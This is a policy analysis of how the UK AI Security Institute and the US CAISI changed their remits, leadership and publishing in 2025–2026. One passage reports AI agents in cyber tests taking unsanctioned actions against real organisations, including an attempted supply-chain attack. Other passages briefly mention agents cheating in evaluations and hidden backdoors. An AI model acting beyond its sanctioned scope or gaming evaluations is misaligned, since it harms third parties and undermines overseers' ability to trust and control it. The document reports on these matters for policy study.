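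Some of the report's figures also went out of date quickly. In the report, the length of hacking task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, the AI Security Institute's estimate was 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two models released after that were ahead of even that trend.

One of them was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and solved 73% of the institute's expert-level "capture-the-flag" tasks, which require exploiting a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025. It failed on Cooling Tower, a second cyber range that imitates an industrial network. The AI Security Institute cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary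 office part of the network, which left its ability to attack the industrial part untested.

The caution was justified, because Anthropic soon gave the institute a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The institute published these results in May, about a month after the first ones. An official still relying on the April finding that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower would by then have been wrong, although the model's name was the same.

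The doubling times come from a separate set of shorter tasks. The institute estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then works out the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The test can therefore show that a model is very capable but can't measure how capable, so the institute is right to treat its latest estimates as highly uncertain.

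In July 2026, AI agents in the institute's cyber tests acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them failed, and the institute knew of no resulting harm, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). In October, the institute published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack on a target through software it depends on.

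The incident reflects badly on the institute's own precautions, but it also helps to settle two doubts about the rename. Meyer had wondered whether the institute still cared about AI getting out of control, and it was publicly investigating that risk. A sceptic might also expect the institute to be lenient with Anthropic's models, because the press release that announced the rename also announced a government partnership with the company on using AI in public services. A separate unit negotiated that deal, and the institute still reported that an Anthropic model was responsible for nearly all of the unsanctioned actions. This is evidence of the institute's independence, though one case doesn't prove it.

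The institute has also carried out Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere, and more openly than he suggested. In July 2026 it published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Chinese open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download. The two models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The institute's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the US centre came out the same month as the GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek results. The institute may share other results only with allies, but other states that rely on its tests have still received more than the Munich speech promised.

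### Was the change political or technical?

There is a reasonable technical case for concentrating on security. Kyle argued in Munich that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and the institute's later results support this. DSIT had also pointed out in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations on national security. Universities, however, can study bias in any public model, and one of the institute's own two bias studies repeated academic work. An institute with a few dozen researchers could sensibly leave bias to others, and the UK institute had begun to do so under the Conservatives, a year before the rename.

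But this explains only why the institute did little work on bias, not why a minister announced at a security conference that it would do none. Research bodies often drop topics without announcing it, and the institute could have continued its existing work under its old name.

The announcement probably had political motives. Meyer read it as part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump, and the timing is consistent with that. Three days earlier, JD Vance had demanded in Paris that AI stay free from "ideological bias". There is no direct evidence of American influence on the announcement, or on the refusal to sign the declaration. The government also had a domestic motive. It had just published a plan to grow the economy with AI, and Kyle stressed in Munich that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". A body focused on terrorism and hacking is easier to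 defend to business, and probably to voters, than one that appears to judge what chatbots may say.

The change was probably both technical and political, with the technical shift coming first and the new name coming from politics. Kyle had told Parliament that the priorities were the ones the team had always had, but Beaumont, the institute's director, wrote at the end of 2025 that "we've shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

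The formal exclusion still has some effect, though little work stopped because of it. Before February 2025, a researcher at the institute who found that a new model gave worse medical advice to women could have published the finding as part of the job. Now the researcher would have to argue that it was a security matter, or hope that a manager would overlook what the minister had said. States that rely on the institute's tests cannot know which studies were never proposed for this reason. However, a later minister could lift the exclusion as easily as Kyle imposed it.

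## What did the US change when it created CAISI?

On 3 June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre stayed inside NIST and kept testing models, but its purpose changed more than its work did. Lutnick gave it six tasks, one of which was to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That duty is awkward because foreign governments may want to use the centre's results when they write regulation.

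### The months before the conversion

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025. The repeal did not abolish the institute, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, but it left the institute vulnerable. On 23 January Trump signed a new order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). White House officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Supporters of an AI safety science institute now had to argue that it served American dominance.

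The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, according to Insurance Journal (2025). NIST's own director had already gone, so neither body had a permanent head when the administration started cutting the federal workforce. Later that month, reporters learned that the administration planned to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, targeting probationary staff, who are typically in their first year. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new, and Axios (2025) could not tell whether the administration objected to their work or just found them the easiest to fire.

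The cuts turned out to be smaller. They affected 73 probationary staff across all of NIST, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* (2025).

The institute had influential defenders, including many of the companies whose products it tested. In October 2024, the technology trade association ITI and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) organised a letter asking Congress to put the institute's work into law. Amazon, Anthropic and Cisco signed it, as did groups that campaign about the dangers of AI, but Congress did not act in time. In March 2025, another coalition wrote to Lutnick, reminding him that NIST's work on AI had begun in Trump's first term (i2Coalition, *Advancing American AI Leadership*, 2025). According to Axios, the coalition suggested a "reshaped approach" that would align NIST's expertise with "security and economic imperatives".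 The changes Lutnick announced three months later fit that description fairly well.

Lutnick probably needed little persuading. At his confirmation hearing he had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted a "light-touch model" for AI like the one for cybersecurity: "Set those standards so the world heeds our standards". He wanted to use the institute for a different purpose than its founders had intended.

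Meanwhile NIST had changed its terms for outside researchers. The institute worked with a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations. In March 2025 Wired reported (republished by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*) that a new agreement for these partners no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of them. NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content from the agreement. It asked partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias", and asked one working group for testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

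Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, noticed that the new wording echoed Trump's January order. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit that worked with the institute, told Wired that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". Biderman was not surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". Wired could not establish whether the White House had been involved, or whether the wording would affect most researchers' work. The episode is good evidence of the political pressure on NIST and weak evidence about the quality of its tests. (The consortium itself kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, according to The National (2026).)

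The government considered keeping "safety" in the institute's name. Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on an early draft of the press release, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before, including international engagement. The final statement uses "safety" only in the institute's old name.

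### The six tasks

In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The criticism is odd because the institute was never a regulator. When the trade publication CIO Dive asked how the new body differed from the old one, the department did not immediately answer. The list of tasks is a better guide to what changed than Lutnick's rhetoric.

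| Task | Compared with the old mandate | For a foreign reader of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Develop guidelines on AI security and help industry write voluntary standards | Continues, but narrows from safety to security | Still useful, on fewer subjects |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Continues, but narrows | Strongest on hacking, biology and chemistry; silence on other risks means little |
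| Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition | Continues the testing, but turns it towards rivalry | Helpful comparisons, on questions chosen for American purposes |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | New as a separate task | Warnings about rivals' models, with no matching task for American ones |
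| Coordinate testing with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Continues | Better-informed tests, but some of the knowledge behind them stays secret |
| Guard against burdensome foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of AI standards | Reverses the cooperative purpose of the international work | A reason to ask what the centre has left out |

The guidelines and the coordination between agencies changed least. NIST had always written voluntary guidance, and the TRAINS taskforce had already brought most of the same departments together. The narrower focus on security still matters to a foreign ministry that uses the centre's guidance. The centre's December 2025 list of projects, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, includes work on making evaluations reproducible and on "prompt injections", in which an attacker hides instructions in the material an AI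 system reads. A ministry can use both, but the list includes nothing on whether an AI system treats job applicants fairly.

### What counts as a demonstrable risk?

Wired reported that under Biden the institute's remit included cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and whether models could become deceptive and dangerous as they advanced. Lutnick told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not define "demonstrable", and his list does not include loss of control, though "such as" leaves room for other risks.

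There is a good case for this focus. Testers can measure whether a model exploits a particular software flaw, and other testers can repeat the experiment. It is much harder to measure whether a future model would resist its operators, and the answer depends heavily on what the testers assume about that model. A small centre that tests only what it can measure well will produce results that foreign experts can check.

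Whether a risk is demonstrable depends partly on whether anyone has built a test for it. The UK institute could show how quickly models were improving at tasks related to self-replication only because it had already decided to test for it. If the US centre waits for someone else to demonstrate a risk, it may start measuring that risk late. A state that relies on the centre's tests therefore shouldn't treat its silence about loss of control as a finding that the risk is low.

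The centre has not read its instructions as narrowly as it could have. It has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations, which is relevant to whether models do what their operators intend. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre therefore still had the expertise to study loss of control a year after "safety" was removed from its name.

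Lutnick did not mention bias in the six tasks, but it returned in the December 2025 list of projects, which includes "measuring foreign political bias in models". A government might well want to know both whether a Chinese chatbot repeats the Chinese government's views on Taiwan and whether an American chatbot favours American views on trade, but the list includes no project on the second question.

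### Adversaries and competition

Lutnick did not name the adversaries. In practice the centre has evaluated Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

The centre's instructions are to assess the capabilities of both American and adversary systems. But the task of finding security vulnerabilities, "malign foreign influence" and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) covers only adversaries' systems. The centre can still look for flaws in American systems, since Lutnick also wrote that the department would identify vulnerabilities "within systems developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the centre's agreements with American developers give it a way to do so.

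States with no testers of their own can benefit from this. Chinese companies publish the parameters of many of their best models, those models are cheap to run, and few governments could find a backdoor in one. A careful warning from the US would help these states, even though the US has an interest in giving it.

Suppose a health ministry is choosing between a Chinese model and an American one. The US centre has published a list of security flaws in the Chinese model and nothing about the American one. Even if the list is accurate, the ministry can't conclude that the American model is safer, because it doesn't know what the same search would have found there. To compare the two, it needs results from the same tests, run with equal effort on both models. If the centre has published such a comparison, the ministry can use it.

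The instruction to assess "the adoption of foreign AI systems" and the state of competition also changes whom the work is for. American officials want to know whether the US is ahead and whether other countries are buying Chinese AI, while a state that relies on the centre's tests usually wants to know whether a given model is safe enough for a given use in its own language. One set of tests can sometimes answer both, but the centre has been told to start with the American questions.

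### The conflict over foreign regulation

The last task should worry relying states most. In 2024, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed "limited national and global coordination on AI safety issues" among the problems the institute had to solve, and supporting such coordination as one of its three goals. Lutnick told the centre to "represent U.S. interests internationally" and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". He did not mention the Network or any other country's institute.

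The centre might find a serious weakness in an American model's safeguards when a foreign regulator wants to require stronger ones before the model goes on sale. Sharing the finding, publicly or privately, would help the regulator bring in a rule that the centre has instructions to resist if the US government considers it burdensome and unnecessary. A more serious finding would be more useful to the regulator, and would therefore increase the conflict between the centre's two duties.

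The conflict does more damage to the completeness of the centre's evidence than to the accuracy of what it publishes. Falsifying a score would be risky, because the developer knows how its model performs and the UK institute may have tested the same model. Officials can more easily act on the instruction by declining to run a test, delaying a report, keeping it private or describing a result in milder words. Foreign readers can check the method behind a published score, but they can't check a report that the centre never released.

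One could defend the task as a way to improve regulation, but only if the centre is equally willing to publish evidence in favour of a rule, which its instructions do not require. Lutnick's phrase "burdensome and unnecessary" leaves room for rules that are necessary. Governments that know little about a technology may regulate it clumsily, and good American evidence could persuade them to drop a pointless rule or write a narrower one. Governments usually leave the defence of their companies abroad to trade officials and diplomats, who are not generally seen as neutral experts.

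Oduro (2025) took a harsher view in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, arguing that the task put the Network itself in question and that the centre seemed interested "in capture" rather than collaboration. But the US centre was still working with the UK institute in July 2026, when they published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the duty to test and the duty to protect American companies did not conflict there. A joint report on a dangerous weakness in an American model would be a much better test of Oduro's prediction.

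Some of the tension is older than the Trump administration. Oduro herself thought it naive to pretend that the old institute had no role in asserting American dominance. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reported that some members of Congress had discussed moving the centre to another department because that mission could clash with safety. The clash came from the institute's place in the department until June 2025, when Lutnick wrote it into the centre's instructions.

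In late November 2026, after the centre had changed its name again, NIST's official page for it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still listed the six tasks from the instruction almost word for word, with "SI" (super intelligence) in place of "AI".

The other half of the task is to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The old institute also wanted influence over standards, but the new aim is blunter. In February 2026 the centre launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, meant to help them work securely and with one another, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Other countries may be glad to adopt such standards, but a standard also determines which properties get measured, and its American authors have orders to look after American interests.

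### The favourable reading

Many people who had feared for the institute were relieved. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had called the planned cuts "a gift to China" in February. In June he called the conversion "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Trade groups were also positive. ITI welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing, while the Business Software Alliance was more guarded and looked forward to "learning more about the details".

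Carson had a point, because much of the old institute's work continued. The centre stayed in NIST, an agency with a long record in measurement, and close to NIST's scientists. It kept the job of testing the most advanced models and the old institute's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to MeriTalk, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. Transformer's sources said in July 2026 that the centre was still testing and researching advanced models as it had under Biden.

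This support is less reassuring for a foreign government. Supporters were comparing the new centre with no centre, since closure had looked likely in February, and they were mostly judging it by what it would do for the US. An American software company has no reason to object if the centre argues against European rules, and may welcome it. MeriTalk reported that the centre has also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the administration's priorities. A state that relies on the centre's tests would want to know whether the new terms affect what the centre may share abroad.

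Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. This is compatible with Carson's view, because Carson was describing the centre's work, most of which survived, while Carvao was describing the reasons for it. A state that reads the centre's test of a model's hacking ability depends mainly on the work, but the reasons also matter if it hopes to hear promptly about a flaw in an American product.

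### How the US and UK changes differ

Both governments took "safety" out of the name, moved towards national security and lost interest in whether AI treats people fairly. Oduro argued that research agendas in both countries had narrowed to the harms that most threaten the nation state. Neither government needed a new law to make these changes. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte had planned to reintroduce a bill to create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability", but Lutnick announced the US change first in a ministerial statement, much as Peter Kyle had done in Munich.

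Kyle removed bias from the UK institute's scope but explicitly kept loss of control. Lutnick did not explicitly exclude any subject from the US institute's scope, but he left loss of control out of his examples. He also added duties that have no equivalent in Kyle's announcement, most importantly the duty to oppose foreign regulation.

The US motives are easier to establish than the UK government's political reasons, which outsiders have had to infer. The Trump administration stated its reasons openly, first in the January order on "global AI dominance" and then in Lutnick's statement. It also had a predecessor's policy to undo, whereas Kyle's government had already run the UK institute for seven months under its old name.

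Lutnick overstated the US change. He announced a break with years of "censorship and regulations", but assigned the centre much of the testing that the old institute had already been doing. Kyle, by contrast, understated the UK change when he said that the institute's work would stay the same, since he also ruled out a subject that the government had once promised to cover.

For states that rely on the institutes' tests, the British change is easier to work around than the American one. A government that wants evidence on bias knows that the UK institute will not supply it, and can ask a university or test a public model itself. The American change could affect findings on any subject, from hacking to biological weapons, because any of them could help a foreign government justify a rule for an American model.

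## Who controls the US centre and what it publishes?

The Commerce Department formally controls the US centre through NIST, and this did not change in 2026. But the White House appears to have gained a large say over who leads the centre and what it publishes. Much of the evidence comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, so the table separates the public record from claims from unnamed sources.

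| 2026 | Public record | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Chris Fall becomes director | The White House forces out Collin Burns after four days; the Commerce Secretary invites two White House officials to co-manage the centre |
| May | An announcement of new testing agreements disappears from the website | Staff had orders to remove it |
| June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which does not name the centre | White House officials tell the centre to stop publishing its model reviews |
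| July | Fall resigns; two assessments of Chinese models come out | The White House pushed Fall out too |
| August | The White House calls its testing framework final but does not publish it | |
| September and October | The centre becomes CAISSI | Three senior officials are to move to the White House |
| November | The centre still has no permanent director | Its officials report informally to a White House office |

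### Three directors in four months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the centre's director on Monday 20 April and had left by Thursday. The White House pushed him out because officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, according to anonymous sources in a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). MeriTalk, also relying on the Post, wrote that Burns had to leave after the White House realised where he had worked.

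Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and the government had responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

In the Commerce Department's milder account, reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), the department had chosen Burns but picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. An unnamed department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. In both accounts the government chose Burns and then changed its mind, but they differ on whether the White House or the department made the decision and whether Burns had properly started.

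Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, the director's former employer. If that is right, the White House removed the head of a testing body partly because of a quarrel with one of the companies it tests. The director might also have had a conflict of interest, since the centre tests Anthropic's models. But none of these accounts gives that as the reason, and the centre kept Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, as its head of AI safety.

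At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre. One was Michael Kratsios, the science policy director who had rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit. The other was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the invitation became public only on 12 October, when the news site The Information reported it, citing a senior Commerce official. The official said Lutnick had made the invitation six months earlier.

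If the official is right, Lutnick invited the White House to help run the centre, so the later events look less like a hostile takeover. It is unclear whether the two men accepted or what co-managing would have involved. Cairncross, at least, was reportedly giving the centre instructions by June.

Fall held the post for three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation on 20 July and put NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in temporary charge, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A department official said that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick citing public reports that the White House had "abruptly ousted" Fall as well as Burns (Khanna, 2026). The evidence that Fall was ousted is weaker than the evidence for Burns, because the department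 confirmed a resignation and gave an ordinary explanation for it.

The department expected to name a successor within weeks. On 8 November the centre still had no permanent director, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Raman, who had joined NIST only on 30 June, was still running both the centre and the rest of the agency.

The centre's staff have no permanent head who could defend a finding that another part of the government would rather not see published. The centre kept testing models through most of these changes, so the lack of a permanent head does not make its results wrong.

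### What the June order set up

In May the US Commerce Department deleted a web page about the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had published the details on 5 May, and the page was gone by the following Monday. Under the agreements, the companies would submit new models for security testing before release. The tests would look for vulnerability to cyberattack, risks of military misuse and other national security flaws, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. Fall said the agreements would help the centre "scale our work in the public interest", as quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

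Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) cites a source who said staff were told to take it down but not why. The White House and the Commerce Department would not comment on the record, even on whether the testing programme was continuing. In June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) cited a source who connected the removal to the White House's work on a new executive order.

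That work had set off a fight within the government. The hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington, and they could not agree on who should test such models. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes three camps: the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies, and officials who sided with the AI industry. Trump called off one version of the order at the last minute.

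He signed the final version on 2 June. It is Executive Order 14409, and the official text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the main jobs to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to set up a process that works roughly as follows:

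1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does cross it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
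4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Trump's order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come before its public release. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. Some press reports instead count the 30 days back from public release.

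The review is voluntary. Trump specified that this part of the order should not be read as permitting any compulsory licence or approval. A developer can decline without breaking any rule in that part, but the government can apply pressure in other ways, as it showed when it restricted exports of Anthropic's models.

Industry had some success in shaping the order. A rejected draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people the three agencies must consult.

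That addition is the closest the order comes to giving the centre a role. The agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary "through" the director of NIST, and the centre is part of NIST. But Trump did not name the centre in the order, although Lutnick had made it industry's main contact for testing a year earlier. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the government was reducing the centre's role or only redefining it. The Commerce Department declined to answer questions about this.

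The new process is narrower than the centre's own work, because the classified benchmarks cover hacking, whereas the centre's instructions from June 2025 also include biological and chemical weapons. The new process is also much more secret. There are decent reasons to classify such tests, since developers could train their models to pass published ones, and an adversary could learn from them what the NSA considers dangerous. But the secrecy also means that nobody outside a small group can tell whether the tests are any good.

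*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, makes this criticism in more detail. It argues that no outside expert can catch an error, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation proposed that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should check the evaluations. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation also wanted NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, since the order contains none.

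This would make mistakes less likely but would not give other countries much more to read. The outside assessors would also work in secret, so a foreign government would have to trust them instead of the NSA. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not release it. It also did not disclose what the tests measure or when companies would start using them, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

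The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies to get details of the framework. It alleged that the framework could be hiding manipulation and corruption, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The secrecy makes the allegation hard to test, but it isn't evidence that the allegation is true.

The government reached an agreement with the group that month. But Cairncross's office later declined in a letter to produce key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

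The order does not name the centre, but the centre seems to have a part in the framework. Transformer wrote in July that the centre would reportedly play a "crucial" role, and Reuters described it in October as playing a role in testing models before deployment. So the fears in June that the administration had cut the centre out were probably exaggerated. Without the document, an outsider cannot tell whether the centre designs the tests, runs them for the NSA or only advises, or whether it may pass any of the results to another government.

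### When and why the centre stopped publishing

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that White House officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the new order. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal's story relied on unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The centre would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Neither the White House nor the centre immediately answered Gizmodo's questions, and a White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

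Before this, CAISI had published fairly freely on Chinese models. On 1 May, for example, it released its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best ones.

On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). In his letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, he supported the new order and the NSA's part in it. He also argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's public work on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August, after Budd's letter.

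Budd also read the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The wording is unclear, and the director may only have the power to decide which models are covered. On either reading, Trump mentioned only AI developers and researchers as people who might see the assessments, not foreign governments or the public.

The pause was not complete, as two assessments appeared in July, after the instruction. NIST (2026) released the first, the joint report with the UK institute on Kimi K3, on 23 July and updated it on 12 August. In the second, a 21-page report, CAISI assessed the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models.

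Both reports are about Chinese models. The administration had good reasons to make an exception for them, because warnings about Chinese AI support its aim of selling American AI abroad and bring no bad publicity to American companies. Nobody has published a rule making this exception, and two reports are little evidence that one exists.

Khanna's letter of 13 August complicates this explanation. He wrote it as the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China's Communist Party. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration had told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat the party's talking points and censor answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that the centre had left such findings out of its latest evaluations. The findings would have embarrassed China, not an American company, so protecting American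 companies cannot explain their omission.

He asked Lutnick to justify the leadership changes, the deleted web page and the block on publication, and to say whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He wanted answers by 1 September. In November the Associated Press still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions.

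According to the Journal, the instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models, including Mythos, for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. This worry is reasonable, because a detailed report could show an attacker which model to choose and how to use it most effectively.

But the danger of publishing scores explains only part of what happened. The UK institute continued to publish hacking results for leading American models, including OpenAI's in December. The US centre itself put its name to a report on how well Kimi K3 can hack, though the model was already available to the public. That would have been a strange exception if publishing scores were too dangerous.

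The centre may also have lost a struggle over who handles AI testing. The Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and for the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Such a struggle would help explain why the page about testing agreements was deleted in May, since it contained little that a hacker could use. Security and rivalry probably both played a part, but the only evidence of rivalry comes from anonymous sources.

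The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out the order, but it continued after the White House declared the framework final on 3 August. The reason is not clear from the official timetable. The government may not consider the order fully carried out until companies are using the framework, or the pause may have become the normal arrangement without an announcement.

### Closer to the White House

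On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than any human, but the president uses it for AI in general. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), is much older than its current title. NIST last edited the page on 30 September, the day after the order.

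The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name Reuters was using by 12 October. This change mattered even less than the one in 2025, because the centre's tasks stayed the same. It gives foreign officials no reason to conclude that the centre now tests only superhuman systems, or that it is a new body whose earlier results no longer count.

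Trump then gave more people a claim to direct AI policy by naming four officials in early October to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The group has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of the four, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, is responsible for coordinating the government's efforts to keep the US ahead in AI. It is not clear what power, if any, the group has over the centre.

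About a week later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to co-manage the centre in the spring. The Information's source, a White House official, said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions. Reuters relayed the story but did not have the three officials' names and could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department.

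In an Associated Press article on 8 November, two former government officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

The two stories may describe the same plan at different stages. Their sources are different kinds of people, and one is inside the White House and apparently favours the change, so some shift has probably taken place. Its exact form is much less certain. The government has not published an order transferring the centre, and NIST still listed the centre as its own in late November.

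An informal arrangement is in some ways worse for outsiders than an open transfer. A formal order would normally identify who was in charge, so Congress or a foreign partner could ask that person why a report had not appeared. As things stand, the Commerce Department can refer the question to the White House, which can answer that the centre belongs to Commerce.

### Would closeness bring money and influence?

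Congress gives the centre $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the centre's funding for 2026 at about $15 million and wrote that the UK institute has almost six times as much. Transformer's figure for the centre is higher mostly because it includes a $10 million government loan for modernising technology, spread over two years. Both comparisons imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million, consistent with the £66 million the UK institute states. The UK institute also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

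Some in Washington support spending more on the centre. Kratsios has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Republican congressman Jay Obernolte thought it needed close to $100 million a year. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger and better-funded centre, although the centre tests its models. A House spending rule caps what a pending bill could provide at $20 million, so the centre is unlikely to get a budget as large as its British counterpart's soon.

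Some people therefore see an advantage in the new reporting line, and told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Events in 2026 give this view some support. When the government was deciding what to do about Anthropic's models, Fall reportedly received a briefing on their technical capabilities, and his staff appear to have tested one of them. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome. Officials in and around the White House had made the decisions, and testers who work there might at least be present when such decisions are made.

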